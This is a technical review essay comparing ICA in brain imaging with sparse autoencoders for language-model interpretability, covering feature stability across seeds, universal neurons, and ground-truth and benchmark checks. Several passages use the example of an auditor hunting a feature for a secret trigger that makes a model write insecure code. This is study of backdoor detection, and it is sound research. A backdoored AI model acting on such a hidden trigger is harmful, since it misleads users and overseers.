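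Daubechies and colleagues argued that the ICA algorithms Infomax and FastICA work on brain scans because brain maps are sparse, with few active voxels, and that independence contributes little. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. The disagreement began with simulated images of boxes.

Each image had 10,000 pixels and contained a box of active pixels, which covered 15% of the area in one image and 20% in the other. If the boxes overlap in 3% of the area, the images are independent, because 15% × 20% = 3%. If the boxes do not overlap, the images are dependent, because no pixel is active in both. Daubechies and colleagues tested whether the algorithms could recover the original images from two weighted sums of them.

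When the values of the active pixels varied as much as those of the background, Infomax and FastICA both separated both pairs. When the active values varied less, both algorithms failed on the independent pair and succeeded on the dependent one, the opposite of what one would expect if they relied on independence. A more flexible algorithm did better on the independent pair. With boxes of 4% and 5%, Infomax and FastICA succeeded however much the boxes overlapped. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that sparsity mattered much more than independence.

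Calhoun and colleagues pointed out that changing a box's size also changes the distribution of pixel values in the image. We can see the problem in an idealised image whose pixels are 1 in a fraction p of the area and 0 elsewhere:

excess kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

The excess kurtosis of an image containing a box of active pixels is about 15 when 5% of the pixels are active, close to 0 at 21% and −2 at 50%. Sparse images are therefore strongly non-Gaussian, as ICA requires, while images with boxes of intermediate size can have the same kurtosis as a Gaussian. At 95%, the excess kurtosis is about 15 again, although almost every pixel is active. An image with a very large box can therefore show whether ICA selects for sparsity or for independence.

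Calhoun and colleagues ran this test with independent sources, pixel values drawn from the same distributions as in the failed case, and many random mixtures. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect separation, and they count anything below 0.1 as good. The ICA-EBM algorithm can adapt to many kinds of distribution.

| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | Infomax error | ICA-EBM error |
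|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Infomax and FastICA did best on the very large boxes, which were the least sparse. They failed on the medium and large boxes because the sources poorly matched the algorithms' assumptions. Infomax is normally set up for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails. When Calhoun and colleagues set it up for a flatter one, its error on the large boxes fell from 0.92 to 0.03.

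They also rejected a claim that the algorithms had separated sparse Gaussian sources, which would be impossible under ICA's theory. Each source in that example switched between two Gaussian distributions with different variances. A signal that is close to zero half the time and Gaussian otherwise is far from Gaussian overall, with an excess kurtosis of about 3.

Daubechies and colleagues had also scanned three people as they watched two flickering wedges, each covering a third of a disk. When a third of each wedge overlapped the other, the two patterns of brain activity were independent within the part of the brain that responded to the disk. ICA recovered the patterns about as well whether or not they were independent. It usually did better when the researchers included more of the surrounding brain, which made the patterns sparser.

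Calhoun and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, but their argument about distributions applies to it. By the formula above, an on-off pattern that covers a third of a region has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, and the usual version of Infomax handles such sources badly. If the same pattern covers 5% of a larger region, its excess kurtosis is 15. The larger region also supplies more voxels to learn from. We therefore can't determine from this experiment whether sparsity itself helped or whether it helped by making the patterns less Gaussian.

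I think Calhoun and colleagues are right about what the algorithms optimise, but Daubechies and colleagues were right that a successful decomposition does not show that the brain's networks are independent, which matters more to users. The algorithms also separated dependent boxes, which Calhoun and colleagues accept and say was already well known. McKeown and colleagues had written in 1998 that the standard function in Infomax biases it towards sparse maps.

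ICA doesn't reliably produce sparse maps either. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Brain Network Estimation with Sparse ICA in Non-Human Primate Neuroimaging* that most ICA maps in such studies are dense, and that researchers choose an often arbitrary cutoff to decide which areas to include. They and their co-author Calhoun use a version of ICA that enforces both independence and sparsity.

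### Sparse autoencoders on brain scans

Researchers have since applied SAEs to brain imaging, which allows a direct comparison with ICA. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) used scans of eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. It decomposed each visual region of the brain separately, then examined the 0.2% of photographs that most strongly activated each unit (component or feature). An AI model had labelled the photographs with about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth" or "surfing". A unit's score for a concept was the share of its top photographs that showed the concept, with an adjustment for rare concepts. A concept counted as found if at least one unit scored above 0.5 for it.

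The researchers also used another model to predict brain responses to about 120,000 more photographs. The table shows the average number of concepts found per person, with and without these predicted responses.

| Unit | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| ICA components | 11 | 207 |
| SAE features | 104 | 219 |
| Both ICA and SAE | 105 | 250 |

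With only the measured scans, ICA found fewer concepts than voxels did. SAEs found more than voxels both with measured scans alone and with predicted responses, but in the second case they were only slightly ahead of ICA. ICA was slightly ahead in another comparison, where both methods were trained on measured and predicted responses. One ICA decomposition found 18.1% of the concepts and one SAE found 15.7%, while pooling several of each raised the figures to 18.3% and 17.4%. When the researchers scored the single decompositions on measured responses alone, the figures fell to 10.4% for ICA and 5.6% for the SAE. Some of the apparent gain from predicted responses may therefore reflect regularities in the model that made the predictions.

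ICA and SAEs also found partly different concepts. Adding SAE features to ICA components raised the share of concepts found by 2.1 percentage points over the better method alone, whereas adding a second set of ICA runs raised it by only 0.2. A sparsity penalty helped the autoencoders but wasn't essential. The widest ones found 18.2% of the concepts without a penalty and 25.0% with a strong one.

Wasserman and colleagues also compared their results across people. In a region that responds to bodies, the sets of concepts found in two people overlapped by 84% on average, and the sets for all eight people by 61%. But in seven of the nine regions they report, the overlap between pairs of people was not significantly greater than the overlap between randomly matched regions. Many of the same concepts seem to appear throughout the visual system, so finding one in the same region of two brains is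 weaker evidence than it sounds.

The score is also higher for units that respond to things people can name. Even with ICA and SAEs combined, the researchers could match under 2% of the concepts to the first visual area, compared with about 19% to the region for bodies. The first visual area is known to detect edges and other simple patterns, which a list of objects and scenes mostly omits. A neuron in a language model could likewise score low because the list of concepts omits what it responds to.

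### Sensors and working parts

The difficulties with ICA also apply to language models, because they come from decomposing data, whatever produced it. A researcher still has to choose how many components to extract and which statistical assumption to rely on, and a stable result can be wrong. Some practical problems are smaller, since a researcher can record billions of activation vectors without a scanner's noise. The original reason for not using the raw measurements as units applies less well to language models.

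An electrode mixes sources because electrical currents spread through the head and their effects add up at the scalp. The brain doesn't use this total. Moving the electrode a few centimetres changes the recorded mixture without changing the brain's activity, so when an electrode responds to both a blink and a sound, this partly reflects its position on the head. A voxel also sums over many nerve cells, and its boundaries depend on the scanner's settings.

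An MLP neuron is part of the model's mechanism, because later layers use its output. Setting a neuron to zero changes the model's computation and may change the text it produces, whereas deleting an electrode's channel changes only the researcher's data. If a neuron responds in the same way to two unrelated things, a dictionary that assigns them separate features may describe the inputs better, but it adds a distinction that the neuron's output does not contain.

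The residual stream is more like a set of electrodes, because its coordinates are sums along largely arbitrary axes. Experience with brain imaging is therefore a better reason to decompose the stream than to decompose the neurons.

Even so, a part can contribute to a computation without having a meaning of its own. If later layers use the combination of early-layer neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security", each neuron contributes to the computation, but an auditor could not understand that computation by examining the neurons one at a time.

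## Whether a sparse dictionary finds the same features twice

Neuroscientists check an ICA decomposition by repeating it, often with Icasso, and seeing which components reappear. Researchers can test a sparse dictionary the same way, by training it again on the same activations with a different seed (the number that fixes the random starting point) and counting how many features the two dictionaries share. The language model stays the same, so any difference comes from the dictionary.

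### Matching features between two dictionaries

A dictionary's features have no fixed order, so feature 500 in one run has no particular relation to feature 500 in the next. Researchers therefore compare the features' directions, usually by cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, this is the dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most studies count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never meet this threshold, even though it allows an angle of up to about 46°.

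Suppose two tiny dictionaries, A and B, have these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

A1 and B1 are clearly the same feature. A2 is harder to place, because it is also closest to B1, which A1 matches better. The score depends on the matching rule and the threshold:

| Rule | Matches at 0.7 | Matches at 0.6 |
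|---|---|---|
| Each A feature takes its best match in B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Each feature must be the other's best match | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| One-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the similarities in the one-to-one pairing, so they don't have to choose a threshold. The average here is 0.73. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter test. They pair the features twice, once by decoder directions and once by encoder rows, and count a feature as shared only if both pairings pick the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

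In real dictionaries, the choice between best matches and one-to-one pairing matters less than in this example. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%. The threshold matters much more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) applied the strict test to two dictionaries for the open model Qwen3-8B, one trained on 50 million tokens and the other on 500 million. The test counted 72.8% of features as shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49.5% at 0.5 and 18.2% at 0.7.

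### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained from different random seeds on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the figure was 42%. They then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

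Other studies have reported higher and lower figures. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, required a feature to have a match in each of two other runs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, counted mutual best matches while studying pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. All figures in the table use a threshold of 0.7.

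| Study | Model | Features in dictionary | Share that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% |
| Borobia and colleagues | Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters | 9,216 to 18,432 | 1.1–3.9% |

The bottom row probably reflects how Borobia and colleagues trained their dictionaries more than how dictionaries behave in general. They used only 1.5 million tokens, against a billion for Gerasimov and colleagues, so their main runs must have gone through the same activations at least 27 times. Their dictionary for the unpruned Gemma 3 model left 37% of the variance unexplained. They also found that 50 to 80% of features matched between dictionaries for a model before and after mild pruning. If those dictionaries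 started from the same seed, as seems likely, changing the seed altered the features far more than deleting a fifth or more of the model's weights did.

Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect of training data by comparing BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B from smaller training runs with one trained on 500 million tokens. Under the strict test, 2.2% of features matched at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. But the model's predictions were already almost as accurate with the 5-million-token reconstructions as with those from the full run, and most other benchmark scores did not improve steadily with more data. An auditor therefore can't infer from good benchmark scores that another run would find the same features.

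Even these percentages may be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs shared a starting point. More training data does not entirely remove the problem either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

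The share of stable features also depends on how many are active per token. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 64% with 64 active features to 56% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. Most features in the last dictionary were dead, but even among the live ones, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so sparsity could guarantee a unique answer with at most 256 active features.

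Larger dictionaries trained from different seeds tend to share a smaller fraction of their features, though they may share more features in total. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the fraction of features that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% at a width of 512 to 54.5% at 32,768, while the number that matched rose from 470 to 17,856.

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent with each other than TopK dictionaries were. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 more stable. At similar sparsity, 81% of L1 features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, but the L1 dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89%. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable on Pythia-160M, with an average similarity of 0.80, after choosing the settings that made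 each type most consistent. Their L1 dictionaries had more features that rarely activated, which lowered the average, so some of the disagreement may come from tuning and from the number of these features.

### What the unstable features contribute

A feature that isn't found again might be noise, or it might be one of several good ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues make the best case that instability is less damaging than it appears from the percentages. They deleted random sets of features from reconstructions of GPT-2's activations, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones activate less often. Deleting the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and made the model's predictions only modestly worse, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage.

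Borobia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they ablated features that survived pruning, the model's output changed by almost exactly as much as when they ablated features that did not. But they compared the original model with one running on an ablated reconstruction. The reconstructions were poor, so most of the change probably came from reconstruction error, which would be the same whichever feature they removed.

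Stable and unstable features also differ in what they respond to. In an AI model's explanations of GPT-2 features, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to words starting with "Tor" or "Div", while stable ones responded to things like reflexive pronouns or expressions of purpose.

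As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Many of the features received explanations that scored well, but the share that reappeared when the dictionary was retrained fell sharply. Retraining a dictionary can therefore expose meaningless features that have convincing descriptions.

### Two seeds, one plane

Unstable features can also describe the same region of activation space in different ways. Suppose a model represents hue as a direction in a plane, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°. Feature activations cannot be negative in a standard SAE, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to cover the plane. A dictionary trained with one seed might learn the directions for red, green and blue, while one trained with another seed might learn those for yellow, cyan and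 magenta.

| Hue of the input | Seed 1: red, green, blue | Seed 2: yellow, cyan, magenta |
|---|---|---|
| Red, 0° | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Orange, 30° | 1.15, 0.58, 0 | 1.15, 0, 0.58 |
| Yellow, 60° | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

For orange, the first dictionary combines 1.15 of red with 0.58 of green, and the second combines 1.15 of yellow with 0.58 of magenta. Both dictionaries reconstruct every hue exactly. If all hues are equally common, they are also equally sparse on average, so their training loss is the same. Both span the same plane, but each feature is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no features match at the usual threshold.

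If activations could be negative, two perpendicular axes would be enough to represent any point in a plane. A second pair turned by 45° would have a similarity of 0.71 to the first, so the usual threshold would count different axes as the same. Lim and colleagues checked whether such false matches were common by comparing when the matched features activate. The median correlation between matched features was 0.90, while the next-closest features had almost no correlation. Most of the matches were therefore real, though this does not show that the matched features have the same effect on the model.

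Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the ambiguity in a 32-dimensional artificial dataset. Eighty of its true features pointed in generic directions, and twenty lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the eighty almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary worked about as well on another, so unstable features seem to occupy a consistent region. But that region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, it has about 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between seeds is inevitable. The researchers acknowledge that shared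 subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

### One feature as evidence

Suppose an auditor reports that feature 9,041 detects a secret phrase and that ablating it stops the model from writing insecure code. The ablation result is evidence about the model regardless of which training seed produced the feature. The auditor needs more support to claim that the model has a distinct unit for the phrase, because another dictionary might divide the same subspace differently. Ablating one direction can also affect related concepts, as ablating "red" would distort yellow and orange in the colour example. The auditor could train several more dictionaries, report how often a matching feature appears, and check that it activates on the same text. If a matching feature rarely appears, ablating the whole subspace would be a better test than ablating one direction in it.

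Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence than finding one. If a feature has a 25% chance of appearing in each run, five runs will find it at least once 76% of the time. If the chance is 5%, five runs will miss it 77% of the time.

Unstable features have a small average effect on ordinary text, but this offers little reassurance about a secret trigger, which might be a rare string of characters much like what unstable features respond to. Song and colleagues found that the rarest features in a TopK dictionary had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from many runs and keeping those that returned most often, with little loss of reconstruction quality. An auditor looking for secret triggers might want to keep the features this method discards.

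Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one run. Using six simple statistics, they ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone and 50% by guessing. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary surrounded it. Crowded features were more stable, though the researchers had expected the opposite. An auditor could use such a score to decide which features to check first, but not as a substitute for checking them.

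### Whether neurons return when a model is retrained

Analysing the same model twice always gives the same neurons. Training the model again from a new seed is a different test, because it changes the network itself. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran it on five versions of GPT-2 trained on the same data. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a baseline:

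excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation after randomly rotating the layer

The rotation gives a baseline for how well neurons would match if their axes were not special. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.20 has an excess of 0.55. The researchers averaged this excess over the other four models and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5.

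In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the baseline, the best match in a rotated layer, may improve faster with model size than the best match among real neurons, which could explain the lower share in the larger model. The share also depends on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small and found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

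The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, a preceding comma or medical text. Their inputs were mostly negative with occasional large positive values, as one would expect of a neuron that detects something rare. The other neurons typically had inputs close to a Gaussian distribution, as a sum of many unrelated signals would. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) likewise reports that more selective neurons were more likely to have a counterpart in another network, though the pattern was weaker in language models than in image models.

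These percentages are not comparable with the 30 to 64% for learned features. The feature studies retrained only the dictionary, while the neuron studies retrained the language model itself, which can change what there is to find. The neuron studies also compared activations and subtracted a baseline, while the feature studies compared directions. A fair comparison would train dictionaries on separately trained models and score their features the same way as the neurons.

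A neuron can also have one clear meaning and not reappear when a network is trained again. For example, one network might have a single neuron for all medical text, while another has separate neurons for drugs and diseases. Still, the low figures are evidence against the idea that training reliably finds one natural set of neurons, at least in these small models with older, ungated neurons. If a developer retrains a model from scratch, an auditor should expect to have to describe most of its neurons again.

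## Testing recovered parts against a known answer

Two training runs can return the same wrong features. To test whether a method recovers the true parts, researchers need ground truth, a case where they know those parts because they built them or measured them independently.

Neither good reconstruction nor a plausible label can replace testing recovered parts against a known answer. The two colour dictionaries with no matching features still reconstructed well. A feature labelled "the word Tuesday" may activate only on that word, but a network that has learned nothing could contain the same feature, because each word enters it as its own vector.

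Neuroscientists had this problem first. They can rarely check a component against the brain itself, so they have checked components against simulated recordings, the physics of the head, and electrical pulses delivered at known places.

### Simulated scans

The SimTB software toolbox simulates fMRI scans from maps and time courses that the user chooses. It multiplies each map by its time course, sums the products and adds noise. In *Preserving subject variability in group fMRI analysis*, Michael, Anderson and colleagues (2014) used SimTB to compare two ways of analysing several people's scans together. Group ICA joins the scans end to end and decomposes them once. Independent vector analysis (IVA) keeps each person's scan separate but looks for components that resemble each other across people.

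In the simplest experiment, five simulated people had the same six maps, which differed from person to person only in strength. Every map and time course that group ICA recovered correlated above 0.999 with the true one. IVA was almost as accurate.

Both methods made mistakes when two maps overlapped slightly in one person. The true maps had a correlation of 0.13, and their time courses were unrelated. Group ICA assumes that maps are independent, so it removed the overlap, returning maps with a correlation of −0.003, and introduced a false correlation of 0.2 between their time courses. IVA's time courses were also correlated, at 0.26. A researcher with only these results might have concluded that the two areas work together.

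Michael and colleagues also requested nine components from data that contained six, one of which had a map in a different place in each person. In the worst case, group ICA's estimate of that map correlated at 0.16 with the true map, compared with 0.99 for IVA's. The time course of one of group ICA's three surplus components had an average correlation of 0.999 with the displaced map's time course. That surplus component would have looked like a real signal, and in a sense it was one, but it did not represent a seventh source.

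These tests are limited because SimTB builds scans by summing maps multiplied by time courses, the same structure ICA assumes. Michael and colleagues also made the time courses almost uncorrelated and kept the maps apart in most experiments. Near-perfect recovery therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that brain data meet those assumptions. According to *Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation*, simulators such as SimTB reproduce some but not all of the known properties of fMRI data. I find the failures more informative than the successes, because the method failed even on data that mostly suited it.

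### Components that obey physics

EEG researchers can use physics to check a component. When the cells in a small patch of cortex are active in step, the voltages they produce on the scalp closely resemble those of a dipole, which is a current source and sink very close together. A component that comes from one such patch should therefore have a scalp map that closely matches the map of a single dipole.

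Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, applied 22 algorithms to 13 recordings, each from 71 electrodes. They fitted the best single dipole to every component and called a component near-dipolar if the dipole left less than 10% of its map's variance unexplained. They also measured how much mutual information (statistical dependence) each algorithm removed from the recordings. The table shows results for seven of the algorithms.

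| Algorithm | Mutual information removed (kbit/s) | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Infomax | 43.07 | 41.6% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0% |
| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4% |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7% |

Across 18 of the algorithms, those that removed more dependence also returned more near-dipolar components. With a stricter limit of 5% unexplained variance, a linear fit accounted for 96% of the variation between algorithms. None of the algorithms used electrode positions, so their design did not favour dipole-like maps. This is good evidence that independence helps to find real sources in EEG.

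But sphering, which finds no sources, scored highest. It is a form of whitening that leaves each component centred on one electrode, so the component's map always looks like a dipole just below that electrode. Delorme and colleagues recognised this and left sphering out of the comparison. They also left out the three algorithms that removed less mutual information than PCA (principal component analysis, which only makes components uncorrelated). Between 27% and 40% of their components were near-dipolar, so including these algorithms would have weakened the pattern considerably.

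The criterion can also reject real sources, such as eye blinks, which fit two dipoles better than one because they involve both eyes. And a map that fits one dipole could still come from a source with another shape.

Nobody knows of a comparable law for directions in a language model. The closest equivalent might be checking whether later layers' weights read a feature's direction, since SAE training normally ignores those weights.

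### A pulse at a known place

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to plan an operation. If a researcher sends a pulse through one of these electrodes while recording from the scalp, the researcher knows the true location of the signal's source. Mikulan, Russo and colleagues (2020) collected such recordings in *Simultaneous human intracerebral stimulation and HD-EEG, ground-truth for source localization methods*, and their main product was a benchmark for other people's methods. *Automated methodology for optimal selection of minimum electrode subsets* describes the dataset as 61 sessions from seven people, with 256 scalp electrodes, and used all the sessions to test a way of choosing fewer electrodes.

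This is the most direct ground truth of the three, but it covers little of the brain. *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* notes that implanted electrodes are sparse and their positions depend entirely on clinical needs. A later dataset of 36 patients adds more sites, but surgeons still chose them for clinical reasons. A pulse is also an easy target, because the method has to locate one artificial source at a known moment, whereas ICA has to separate many natural sources that are active together.

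### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Researchers can test a sparse dictionary the way SimTB tests ICA, by building artificial data from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE on these vectors, each set to match the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

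When all the true features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions matched a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

An SAE can explain two thirds of the variance with the wrong directions because it has so many that some will always partly align with any given vector. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 and accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. If each further direction accounted for 12% of what was left, twenty would account for more than 90%. An SAE does worse because it has to choose its features in one pass, but explaining 67% of the variance is still no evidence that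 its directions are correct.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative descriptions. It succeeded even though the limit didn't always match the true number of active features in a vector, which varied, mostly between about 15 and 25. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the directions, so the other three types failed because of how they train.

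In a second experiment, the true features differed in frequency, from about 3 in a million vectors to 6 in 100. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common. If recovery had depended strictly on frequency, an SAE that recovered 8% of the features would have found only those active in more than about 3% of vectors. For TopK, the cutoff would have been about 0.1%. A secret phrase that triggers insecure code would probably be much rarer than either cutoff.

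### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs could score when their training was restricted. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and restricted some of them in one of three ways. The first kind had random decoder directions that never changed. The second had decoder directions that could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

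The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active features. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature to detect a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test transfers feature activations from one city to another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language people speak in Paris.

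| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two SAEs also scored similarly when a language model used each feature's natural-language description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one with nearly random directions.

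Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted SAEs "match" the trained ones. In their tests across two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The results better support the narrower conclusion that a good score on these tests does not show that a dictionary is good.

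Training can also change a "near random" direction more than the term suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point has a remaining part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and that part can point anywhere. A random direction starts almost at right angles to any given concept, so training could still raise its similarity to that concept to about 0.6, compared with a typical chance similarity of 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions. But this freedom can't fully explain the scores. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduced the free part to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

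### Testing the tests

These scores stay high partly because some of the tests never use the decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) showed this by damaging a standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One version had a shuffled decoder, so every feature activated on the same text as before but had another feature's direction. The other had random weights, with a threshold that kept the number of active features the same.

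| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a bias | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or descriptions, even though it gave almost every feature the wrong direction. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen directions did well on these tests, since their encoders could still learn. The last column gives the baseline for probing accuracy, which is 0.74 with random weights.

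Editing clearly separates the damaged SAEs from the original. But Korznikov and colleagues' random encoder scored 0.64 on the same kind of test with a decoder trained to fit it, so the test may mostly require that the encoder and decoder work together. The features to transfer are also selected by training, and there can be many of them, so a good score does not mean that any single feature represents "country".

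Chanin then tested the benchmarks on artificial data generated from 16,384 known features, some of which were related in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, each with room for 4,096 features, and compared them with a perfect oracle, a dictionary that contained the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right activations. Any sensible benchmark should rank the oracle first.

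The test for removing a bias can give a lower score to a dictionary that is closer to the truth. It starts with a classifier that has learned to use the wrong concept, such as one that predicts a person's profession partly from gender. The experimenter ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the usual setting of ten ablated features, the oracle, a perfect dictionary, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that the oracle needs only one or two features for the unwanted concept, so ablating ten also removes features the classifier needs. With 500 ablated features, SAEs that were closer to the truth generally scored worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

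Probing did better, as its scores generally rose with the true quality of the dictionary, except when Chanin tested concepts the dictionaries had no room for. But an SAE could score almost perfectly while its learned directions were still some way from the true ones. With 16 features, accuracy on single concepts was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

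Many published comparisons also involve differences smaller than the noise. Chanin estimates that two description scores, each from one run with 1,000 sampled features, must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between 0.90 and 0.88 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment came from only 200 features per SAE, which makes the scores noisier, so the gap may not be real. In another experiment, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each. On several benchmarks, including one version of probing, a different SAE scored best with each seed.

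### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model, rather than the dictionary as Korznikov and colleagues did, and trained ordinary SAEs on it. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced every weight with a random number of similar size, and in others they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest.

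For the largest model, descriptions written by a language model predicted the features' activations about as well whether the weights were trained or random. The difference between trained and random weights was larger for small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated. The descriptions then predicted activations little better than chance.

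The control suggests that the good descriptions come from the input text. Even a random network receives the same vector whenever "Tuesday" occurs, and carries some of that information forward through its layers. An SAE can find this information, and the description "the word Tuesday" will be correct, but it describes a property of the text that the network has not learned to use.

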